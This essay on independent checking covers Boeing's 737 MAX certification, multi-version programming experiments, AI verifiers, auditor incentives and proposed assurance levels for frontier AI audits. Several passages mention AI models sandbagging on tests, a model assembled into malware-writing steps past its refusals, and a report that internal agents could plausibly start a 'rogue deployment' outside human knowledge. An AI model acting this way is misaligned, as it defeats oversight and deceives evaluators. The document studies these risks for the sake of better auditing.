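MCAS on the 737 MAX originally operated only at high speed. Flight tests then showed that the airplane handled unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabilizer farther at those speeds. Air pushes less hard on the tail at low speed, so the stabilizer has to move more to have the same effect.

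One of those managers, chief project engineer Michael Teal, later told the House committee that when he approved the change, he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

A change like this should prompt a reassessment of the rating, as IEEE 1012 requires for integrity levels. Investigators gave different accounts of whether Boeing did this. The NTSB reported that pilots had re-evaluated the hazards in a motion simulator after the redesign and left the classification unchanged. JATR found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of any version of the MCAS software after the high-speed version. The House committee said Boeing had failed to re-evaluate the system.

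These accounts are partly compatible. Pilots may have tried the more powerful MCAS in a simulator without anyone updating the written safety analysis. If so, Boeing revisited the rating but repeated the original mistake, since the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had not included the other alerts.

Boeing also had two superficially plausible reasons for not updating its analyses. It considered high speed the critical case, so it saw no need to revise the safety assessment when it extended MCAS to low speeds. It had already given the worst rating, catastrophic, to the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor combined with a false reading from the other, so it did not update that analysis when it introduced MCAS. It therefore missed that MCAS had made a false reading from a single sensor much more dangerous.

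Boeing also reasoned that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would fully correct the stabilizer each time. But if each activation moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees and the crew corrects only 2 degrees, it will be 2.5 degrees out of position after five activations and corrections. MCAS activated more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, and the crew did not fully counter the last few activations.

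In June 2016, a Boeing engineer asked whether repeated activation of MCAS was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", meaning with the stabilizer badly out of position.

After the crashes, the FAA set up what it called an independent team of experts in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing to evaluate Boeing's redesign, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). In its own review, the FAA (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's control over the stabilizer as separate safety issues.

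### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

Boeing employees were responsible for much of the checking that might have caught the bad rating. American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified private individuals, and most aviation regulators do something similar. Under the FAA's program, Boeing ran a unit of about 1,500 people, some of whom decided on the FAA's behalf whether designs met its rules. The FAA office that oversaw the unit had 45 people, including 24 engineers, and also had to do certification work of its own.

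The FAA at first delegated approval of about 40 percent of the 737 MAX's certification plans, and later delegated more. It originally kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then delegated those too. JATR believed that the design would probably have become safer if the FAA had been involved in certifying MCAS.

Delegation left the checkers with weak managerial independence. They represented the FAA, but Boeing employed them. Boeing's procedures required them to try to resolve any question or difficulty inside their unit before involving FAA experts. They could contact the FAA directly to understand a method it had already documented, but then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation.

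In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 percent of the delegated employees who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the House committee. People who felt pressured may have been more or less likely to respond, so the share for the whole unit may differ. JATR separately found signs of undue pressure, and the FAA's own interviews had led to a formal finding about it.

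The committee found several times when information about MCAS stopped inside Boeing:

- In 2013, a delegated employee agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. The meeting minutes warned that calling it new could bring "a greater certification and training impact".
- At least four delegated employees knew about the ten-second simulator result. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
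- In 2016, one of them raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, but did not pass them on to the FAA.

The last case shows why independence has to include a way to report concerns. The employee recognized the danger, but colleagues discounted the concern and nobody outside the company heard it. The committee acknowledged that not all of these failures to report broke FAA rules.

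Boeing also had money at stake. A more prominent MCAS made it more likely that the FAA would require simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per airplane if that happened. Southwest had 200 firm orders, so the discount could have cost Boeing at least $200 million.

Using government staff would not have solved everything, since the committee also documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favor. Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the findings of JATR, which included the FAA and foreign regulators, independently support the report's account of poor communication, thin oversight and pressure on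 Boeing's delegated employees.

### Bad rules or bad use of them?

The rules were arguably at fault. Boeing used its four assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance. A manufacturer had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so it could assume a fast response without showing that airline pilots could manage it. JATR also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the rules for deciding which regulations applied to an updated version of an old airplane. Those rules focused on parts that were changed or affected by a change. The angle-of-attack sensors counted as neither, even though MCAS had given them a dangerous new role.

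The NTSB addressed all seven of its recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alert a failure might cause when they assume that pilots will respond correctly, and it wanted the FAA to develop better ways to test such assumptions. It also asked for standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first. These recommendations would change the process, which the NTSB said was still in use for other aircraft.

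The case against Boeing is also strong. FAA guidance did not require Boeing to rely on one sensor when the airplane had two, and Boeing's own safe-design instructions called for removing a hazard, or adding protections and warnings, before depending on pilots. Boeing knew about the ten-second result and did not tell the FAA. Within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing also asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that MCAS had become more powerful. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

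The two explanations cover different mistakes. The rules allowed an untested assumption about pilots to lower a rating, and Boeing kept that rating after its own test had cast doubt on the assumption. Better conduct at Boeing might have prevented the failure on this airplane, but the next manufacturer could still have made the same assumption in good faith. A rule requiring evidence of how ordinary pilots respond would have helped in both cases. JATR proposed a simple version of this rule, under which the FAA would examine every "major" hazard that depends mainly on the crew's response and ask whether it could be catastrophic.

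This is at most a weak argument against DO-178C's objectives, because they apply only after someone has chosen the level, and programmers can't use them to discover that the choice was wrong.

### The 2020 reform law

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which restricted delegation but did not end it. The FAA can no longer delegate the review of the safety assessment for a critical feature of an airliner until it has validated the assumptions about human behavior. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also approve the individual employees who act for it, and companies may not interfere with their work.

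Putting the law into practice has taken years. An expert panel that the law created reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized its delegated unit, leaving managers fewer chances to retaliate against the unit's members. The panel thought retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings used for furloughs, so part of the problem was a lack of financial independence. That year, the FAA required aircraft manufacturers to set up formal systems for managing safety risks, with deadlines running into 2027. It also updated its safety assessment rules with ideas an advisory group had proposed in the early 2000s. JATR had complained that the delay let manufacturers use "geriatric guidance".

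Boeing still certifies some of its own work. In 2025, the FAA renewed its delegated authority for three years.

The new limit on delegation applies to features whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. It would have covered MCAS because Boeing rated one of its failures hazardous. But if a manufacturer wrongly rates every failure of a new function as only major, the FAA may not learn that it should not have delegated the review.

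## Experiments on whether independence improves checking

Experimenters can better estimate how much difference independence makes by giving the same work to people or programs with different degrees of independence and comparing the results. Accidents such as the 737 MAX crashes can't show this, because nobody knows what more independent checkers would have found on the same project.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

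In the 1980s, some engineers wanted to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately. The versions would run side by side, and the system would act on the majority answer. Testers would also assume an output was correct if two versions agreed on it, which would let them skip the expensive work of finding the right answer another way.

Both ideas assume that programs written independently fail independently, so that two of them will very rarely be wrong about the same input. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, put this to the test. (Leveson later chaired the committee that reviewed the Shuttle's software.)

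Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong.

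Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of the inputs. But they often failed together. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 2,297 inputs, and one from the University of California, Irvine, failed on 936. If their failures were unrelated, the number of inputs on which both failed should have been about:

1,000,000 × 0.002297 × 0.000936 = 2

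The actual number was 325.

Knight and Leveson applied the same reasoning to all 27 programs. From the individual failure rates, they calculated the probability that no program would fail on a given input and the probability that exactly one would, then subtracted both from 1 to get the probability that two or more would fail together. If failures were independent, they would expect fewer than 130 joint failures over a million inputs, but there were 1,255. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 percent confidence. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

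About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not on a computer with limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same parts.

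The students wrote programs rather than checking them, so the result applies only indirectly to checkers. But a reviewer who misunderstands the geometry the same way the programmer did will approve the mistake.

### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of using several versions, and some of his former students attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that the students had followed a "casual programming process", that 200 tests were too few for critical software, and that the problem was too small for the programs to differ much. They also pointed to a UCLA experiment with six programs. The team there removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

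Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in every UCLA experiment that published failure rates. The students had already done their own testing, so the 200 tests were only an entry requirement. They also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed the algorithms in such detail that its programs had little room to differ.

Knight and Leveson's best answer was that the UCLA team had counted identical faults and had not tested statistically whether the programs failed together. Voting fails when most of the programs are wrong about the same input, and different faults can cause that, so counting identical faults misses some of these failures. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, by a group led by NASA, did test whether programs failed together, using 20 programs from four universities. According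 to Knight and Leveson, it reached the same conclusion as they had, and one of their critics was a member of the group.

The critics were right that the experiment was narrow. It used one problem, the longest program had about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had worked as programmers for less than a year. Stricter development methods might have prevented some of the shared faults, although neither side had data on that.

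Voting among several versions still made the software much more reliable. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a majority of three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, a majority would have failed on about one, so an engineer who assumed independence would have expected the software to be about 40 times more reliable than it was.

Further experiments may never settle the question for the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at the extreme reliability such systems need. If a system must fail no more than once in a billion hours, testers can't run it long enough to see whether two versions fail together.

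### AI agents that check AI-written code

Today one AI agent can write a program and another can check it. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, adapted the three kinds of independence in IEEE 1012 to this situation:

| Kind | For human checkers | For an AI verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | They did not build the system | It does not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests, and may be a different model |
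| Managerial | They answer to a separate organization | The process that runs the builder cannot start, configure or stop it |
| Financial, which becomes "incentive" | Someone other than the developer controls their budget | Its objective is not tied to the builder's success |

The experiment tested only technical independence. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services (one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans) and tests for each. A second copy of the model, with no access to the first copy's conversation, then acted as verifier. It wrote tests from the specification alone, then added more after reading the code. In another condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the verifier.

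Sion and April compared the tests using 46 seeded faults, which are small errors planted in otherwise correct programs. Two models from other companies wrote 32 of the faults, so the researchers' expectations did not shape all of them. The researchers ran the whole process five times for each service.

| Who wrote the tests | Seeded faults detected | Tests that wrongly rejected a correct program |
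|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| The same model in a fresh context | 95.4% | 0.7% |
| A model from another provider | 85.1% | 2.3% |

The main analysis compared detection fault by fault. The fresh verifier did better than the builder on 11 faults, worse on one, and the same on the other 34. After correction for testing two hypotheses, the p-value was 0.006, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

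The builder understood the specification but did not test some of the requirements it had implemented correctly. For example, the payment service had to recognize a repeated request from the same user even in a new session. The builder programmed this correctly but never tested it. Its tests missed a planted fault in this behavior and a similar fault in all ten opportunities, while the fresh verifier's tests caught them in six.

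Some of the gain may have come from extra work, though. The fresh verifier processed about 126,000 tokens (small chunks of text) per run, and it could improve its tests after seeing errors the tests had missed. The builder got no equivalent second attempt. A verifier that saw only the specification and got no such feedback still detected 90.6 percent of the faults, but it also did work the builder had no chance to do. NASA's results are hard to interpret for the same reason.

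GPT-5.5, the verifier from another provider, did worse than the fresh copy of Claude on 13 faults and better on none. This comparison is a poor test of diversity, because Sion and April compared only one pair of models and GPT-5.5 may be worse at this task. GPT-5.5 also processed only about 70,000 tokens per run.

The experiment had other limits. All of the builder's finished programs were correct, so the verifiers had no naturally occurring bugs to find. On the equipment service, the builder and the fresh verifier detected exactly the same faults.

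Few individual tests raised false alarms, but under a rule that any failed test stops the release, the fresh verifier would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Most of the false alarms came from a defect in the researchers' testing software, which ran some tests without the inputs they needed. With that fixed, the verifier would still have blocked a correct program in eight runs. Someone therefore has to review an AI verifier's findings before acting on them, much as NASA's analysts review each other's most serious issues before sending them to a project.

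### Do different language models make the same errors?

Other researchers have compared many more models and mostly find that models from different companies fail together much more often than they would by chance.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was drawing a circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contained them.

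Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. About two-thirds of the groups never failed, but the rest failed on an average of about 416 inputs, nearly as many as the worst group. When two of the three programs share a mistake, they outvote the one that is right.

Using different models helps somewhat. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs from 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24 percent when all five came from the same model. Failures overlapped most on unusual inputs, such as the largest value a program must accept, where a second check would be most valuable.

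The same problem affects models that judge text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences related, for example whether one followed from the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that the panel was worth:

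9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

The panel of nine models was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent, whereas nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94 percent of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. Those people often disagreed, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings that the models share.

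Models' errors overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

A developer might respond by choosing a checker from a different model family, but this can achieve less than it seems. If two models each accept a share *e* of false claims, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is:

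e² + r × e × (1 − e)

Suppose each model accepts 20 percent of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both models accept the same 9.8 percent of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but both models become more accurate, so that each accepts 15 percent, it falls to 6.8 percent.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured the two correlations in 15 models by reading the models' judgments from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another way of reading the judgments, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. A more accurate checker may therefore be better than one that merely comes from a different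 family.

It is unclear whether models are becoming more alike as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. Both could be true, because the first result is about choosing the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and the second is about failing the same software tests. Most models in these studies are also weaker than the best now available.

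Human evaluators can share blind spots too, especially if they trained with the developers they check or move in the same professional networks.

### Paying pollution auditors differently

A checker who notices a problem may have a financial reason not to report it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories had to have their emissions audited every year. Outside firms did the audits, but the factories chose and paid those firms.

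Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test an alternative. They randomly placed about half of 473 factories in a new system for two years, and the rest kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper measurements. Factories in the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
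- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as if chosen to pass without attracting attention.

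The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Firms that audited factories in both groups reported more honestly under the new system, where their incentives were different, so the improvement didn't depend on attracting better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than those in the old one. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. This result is less secure than the one on honesty, because a few very dirty factories in the old system strongly influenced it. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11.

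The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from changing who paid, because every factory in the new system got all the changes together. The researchers had too few factories to test each change separately, and they expected the changes to depend on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, they could look for a lenient one even if a central fund paid. Without repeat measurements, auditors could keep the higher fee and go on inventing numbers. The repeat measurements are an extra check on the auditors, not a form of independence.

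The bonus for accuracy started a year after the other changes, which hints at its separate effect. The pollution that auditors reported in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But the bonus began for every auditor in that system at the same time, so something else could have caused the increase. Even if the bonus caused it, paying for accuracy is different from taking the budget away from the factory.

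AI companies still largely control who evaluates their systems and who pays, much as the factories did. But Gujarat's engineers could return to the same chimney within a couple of weeks and measure the same pollutant. An auditor's judgment that a company's safeguards are adequate is much harder to repeat, so rewarding auditors for accuracy would be harder.

### What follows for each kind of independence

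The most direct evidence is about technical independence. There is good reason to have someone who doesn't share the builder's context write tests from the specification, but little reason to treat a second team or model as statistically independent just because it worked separately. When two checkers agree, a regulator should therefore give the second opinion less weight than if it were statistically independent of the first.

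The evidence on financial independence strongly supports a package of reforms but only weakly supports any one part of it, so a regulator that copied only the central fund could not count on getting Gujarat's results.

Managerial independence has the weakest experimental support of the three. Random assignment of auditors in Gujarat kept factories from choosing lenient ones, but its effect can't be separated from those of the other changes made at the same time. Auditors in both groups already worked for separate firms and followed the same reporting rules, so the experiment didn't test the effect of either condition. Sion and April defined managerial independence for AI agents but didn't test it. The argument that checkers should choose what to examine, and report without the developer's approval, therefore rests mainly on cases such as Boeing's. Researchers could test part of it by randomly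 deciding which developers may review an evaluator's findings before anyone else sees them.

None of these experiments varied how bad a failure would be, so they don't show that more dangerous systems need more independent checkers.

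## The AI Assurance Levels proposed for audits of frontier developers

In January 2026, Miles Brundage and 47 coauthors proposed a scale for audits of frontier AI companies. Its four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. At each higher level, the auditors look deeper into the company and must be more independent of it.

At the same time, Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched a nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), it was founded on the idea that AI companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". AVERI mostly studies and promotes auditing. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute was "not trying to be the auditors exactly", though it planned some pilot audits.

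AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free credits to use models from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

### Accurate findings that mislead

An auditor can be right about everything in an audit and still leave readers with a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four kinds:

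- **Portfolio blindness:** The auditor finds that a company's public chatbot is well controlled, but never looks at an internal research model that has fewer safeguards and can use more tools.
- **Configuration drift:** The auditor tests a system on Monday, and on Thursday the company relaxes a filter. The model hasn't changed, but the audit no longer describes the product.
- **Unsafe assembly of safe parts:** A model refuses to write malware when a user asks for it in a chat. Someone then connects it to software that splits the job into harmless-looking steps, and the model completes them all.
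- **Boundary mismatch:** Customers reach a model through a well-defended interface, but the company keeps the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on a poorly protected server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards.

Boeing made a mistake like the assembly error when it added MCAS to the 737 MAX without reconsidering the sensors.

To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Hardware matters because a company could use it to train a secret model. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and harms from interactions between people and AI, such as emotional dependence. They would not cover broader changes to the economy or society.

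### From trusting the company to ruling out deceit

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditors accept from the company without checking. Financial auditors distinguish error, an honest mistake, from fraud. Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find errors but are less likely to catch fraud, while those at AAL-3 and AAL-4 set out to catch both.

| Level | Length | Access | What auditors still take on trust | Estimated cost | Expected readiness |
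|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–$600,000 | January 2026 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Partial view of the model's workings, many internal records, staff interviews | That their samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
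| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | The same, plus inspections of hardware and buildings | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

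The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depended on large investments starting soon. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 was infeasible.

Suppose a company says it has no model more dangerous than the one it sells.

At AAL-1, the auditors mostly accept a written statement to that effect. They run their own tests on the product, with and without the filters that block dangerous requests, and interview a few key employees. They could discover that the product writes working attack code, but not that the company has a second model.

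At AAL-2, the auditors draw their conclusions mainly from direct evidence. They read samples of training logs and records of how the company used its computing power, and they interview staff in several departments. They repeat some of the company's own evaluations and confirm that the model they are testing is the one customers use. They also look for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. These checks should expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but the auditors will probably miss a second model if the company has kept it out of the records they sample.

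AAL-3 auditors track the company's computing power closely enough to notice any undisclosed training run above an agreed size. They follow major decisions as the company makes them, and the certification lapses automatically when something important changes. A very skeptical outsider still might not rely on the result when the stakes are very high, because the company could have tampered with the monitoring.

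At AAL-4, several separately chosen teams check the company for hidden training runs, even fairly small ones. They use logs that reveal tampering, inspect data centers at short notice, and destroy sample chips to look for hidden modifications. Whistleblowers can earn a bounty for reporting computing power that the company hasn't accounted for. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this standard from arms control and think the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

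Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call deliberate deception the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

This ordering helps readers see which assumption, if false, would undo an audit's conclusion. An audit can still fail when the company is completely truthful, since AAL-1 auditors could miss a well-hidden ability in its model.

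The cost estimates are rough, and the lowest may be too low for audits that rely heavily on AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, used about $400,000 in credits to investigate an incident involving OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI supplied the credits for free, but their value alone falls within the estimated cost range for an entire AAL-1 audit.

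### How independence rises with the level

At every level, Brundage and colleagues want auditors from outside the company, with pay that doesn't depend on what they find. The lead auditor should own no shares directly in the company. Further requirements begin at particular levels:

- **AAL-1:** Auditors disclose their conflicts of interest.
- **AAL-2:** People who move between the auditor and the company must observe a cooling-off period. The auditor must also earn its revenue from a range of clients and disclose the terms of the audit.
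- **AAL-3:** Someone other than the audited company pays. An oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself.
- **AAL-4:** Several teams work without relying on one another or on shared tools, and a government is probably involved.

Auditors may find the AAL-2 rule on revenue hard to comply with. In other fields, a client typically becomes a concern when it provides 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's annual fees. There are so few frontier AI companies that Brundage and colleagues think a higher limit may be necessary.

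Full financial independence begins only at AAL-3. At AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues propose as a near-term goal for leading developers, a company could still choose and pay its auditor. Factories in Gujarat did this, and their auditors falsely reported many pollution readings as legal. Brundage and colleagues recognize the danger, citing Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting before its accounting scandal. They call for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors, including payment by insurers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator, but do not recommend one.

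In August, Brundage suggested pooling money from the industry, or a rule under which companies "can pay but not select" their auditors, according to MINT Research. The successful reforms in Gujarat included taking away the choice of auditor, but the experiment didn't test that change separately.

Managerial independence increases less clearly with the assurance level. Auditors should be free to choose their methods at any level, but a company can comment on draft findings and fix problems before publication. The company may also write the public summary, although the auditor must attest that it is fair.

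The scale combines depth and independence in one number, which can hide information. If auditors spent three years inside a company with full access but the company paid them, they wouldn't meet the AAL-3 rule on payment, yet calling the audit AAL-2 would understate how much they saw. A three-week test by a government laboratory would get AAL-1, however independent the laboratory was. Separate grades for rigor and independence, like IEEE 1012's separate ratings for each form of independence, would give readers more information.

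### Which developers need which level?

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, but they decline to go much further. A regulator can therefore use their scale to learn what an AAL-3 audit involves but not when to require one, whereas IEEE 1012 specifies when each of its levels applies.

They have several reasons for holding back. An investor comparing companies needs less certainty than a government checking compliance with a treaty. There are also too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI, so a demanding law could lead auditors to rush out poor audits. Small companies might also cancel products because they couldn't manage even a basic audit.

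Any fixed threshold may also go out of date. Early rules on frontier AI set thresholds by the computing power used in a model's initial training, but developers have since made more of their gains through later training and by letting models compute longer before they answer. Brundage and colleagues would prefer a permanent body to revise the thresholds as evidence comes in. They compare this body to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges.

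These are good reasons not to fix the whole scale in law, and requiring AAL-3 before anyone can carry it out would only produce audits that are AAL-3 in name only. But if no one else sets the level, the company will choose it when it hires the auditor, and it has an obvious reason to prefer a cheap audit in which the auditor sees little.

Brundage and colleagues also provide much of what a provisional rule would need. They say a higher level may be appropriate when people are more worried about a risk, when a mistaken audit would do more harm, or when a company has strong incentives to cut corners. A regulator could combine these criteria with the claim that the company's safety depends on:

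- If a company says that its model lacks a dangerous ability, AAL-1 may be enough at first, provided that the auditors are skilled at drawing out abilities.
- If the company admits that the model has the ability but says its safeguards prevent misuse, the auditors need AAL-2 to see whether staff follow the written procedures.
- If a disaster could result from a hidden model or a false record, only AAL-3 or AAL-4 would address the risk.

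Until auditors can carry out AAL-3 audits, a regulator faced with the last situation would have to decide whether to allow the activity on weaker evidence. The regulator would face this uncomfortable decision even if the level were left unspecified.

Price is unlikely to be the main obstacle to AAL-2 audits for large developers. Illinois's new audit law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million audit would cost a company at that threshold 0.2 percent of its revenue.

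Brundage and colleagues distinguish AAL-1 from AAL-2 by capability instead of consequence. As an illustration, they suggest that the "most advanced" developers could be those that, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art. Capability is a reasonable stand-in for danger when nothing better is available. But a specialized biology model could be dangerous despite doing poorly on general tests, and they acknowledge that their definition of frontier AI would not cover it.

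### Has any audit reached AAL-2?

As of December 2026, no auditor appears to have published an audit labeled AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits.

The closest candidate for AAL-2 is another METR project, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information, such as how the companies used those models, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without people knowing.

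METR examined internal models at four companies, which avoided one common form of portfolio blindness. But it called the exercise a pilot, and the assessment window was only four weeks, while an AAL-2 audit takes months at least. METR's work is more safely described as going beyond a typical AAL-1 audit than as proof that AAL-2 has been reached.

### AVERI's test of Google's model

AVERI's own pilot in August 2026 addressed a practical obstacle to deeper audits. Evaluators normally have to send their test questions to a company's model in readable form, so the company could later train a model on them. Evaluators could avoid this by running the model themselves, but companies almost never share the weights.

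AVERI and Google tried a "double-blind" evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Both first approved the software that would run the test. Google's encrypted weights and AVERI's encrypted questions then went into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents neither could read. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a score.

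According to MINT Research, the technical report on the pilot acknowledged that AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, because AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code and Google's own services helped confirm that the enclave was secure. Legal agreements and code review were a larger burden than encryption, which added less than 5 percent to the computing work.

Google DeepMind (2026) called this the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary "frontier class" model. But the model was probably no longer frontier AI by Brundage and colleagues' definition. It was Google's cheapest model in its family when it became generally available in July 2025, and more capable models already existed, so by August 2026 it was more than a year behind. The pilot is good evidence that the method can protect both sides' secrets on a small commercial model that fits on one chip, but the largest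 models would need many chips working together.

Auditors would need much more than this for AAL-3. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to a company's weights or equipment. The methods ranged from mathematical proofs that reveal nothing about a model beyond the claim being proved to physical sensors. The double-blind method had been tested only on a small model by August, so a date of early 2027 for AAL-3 looks optimistic. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

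### What the levels may miss

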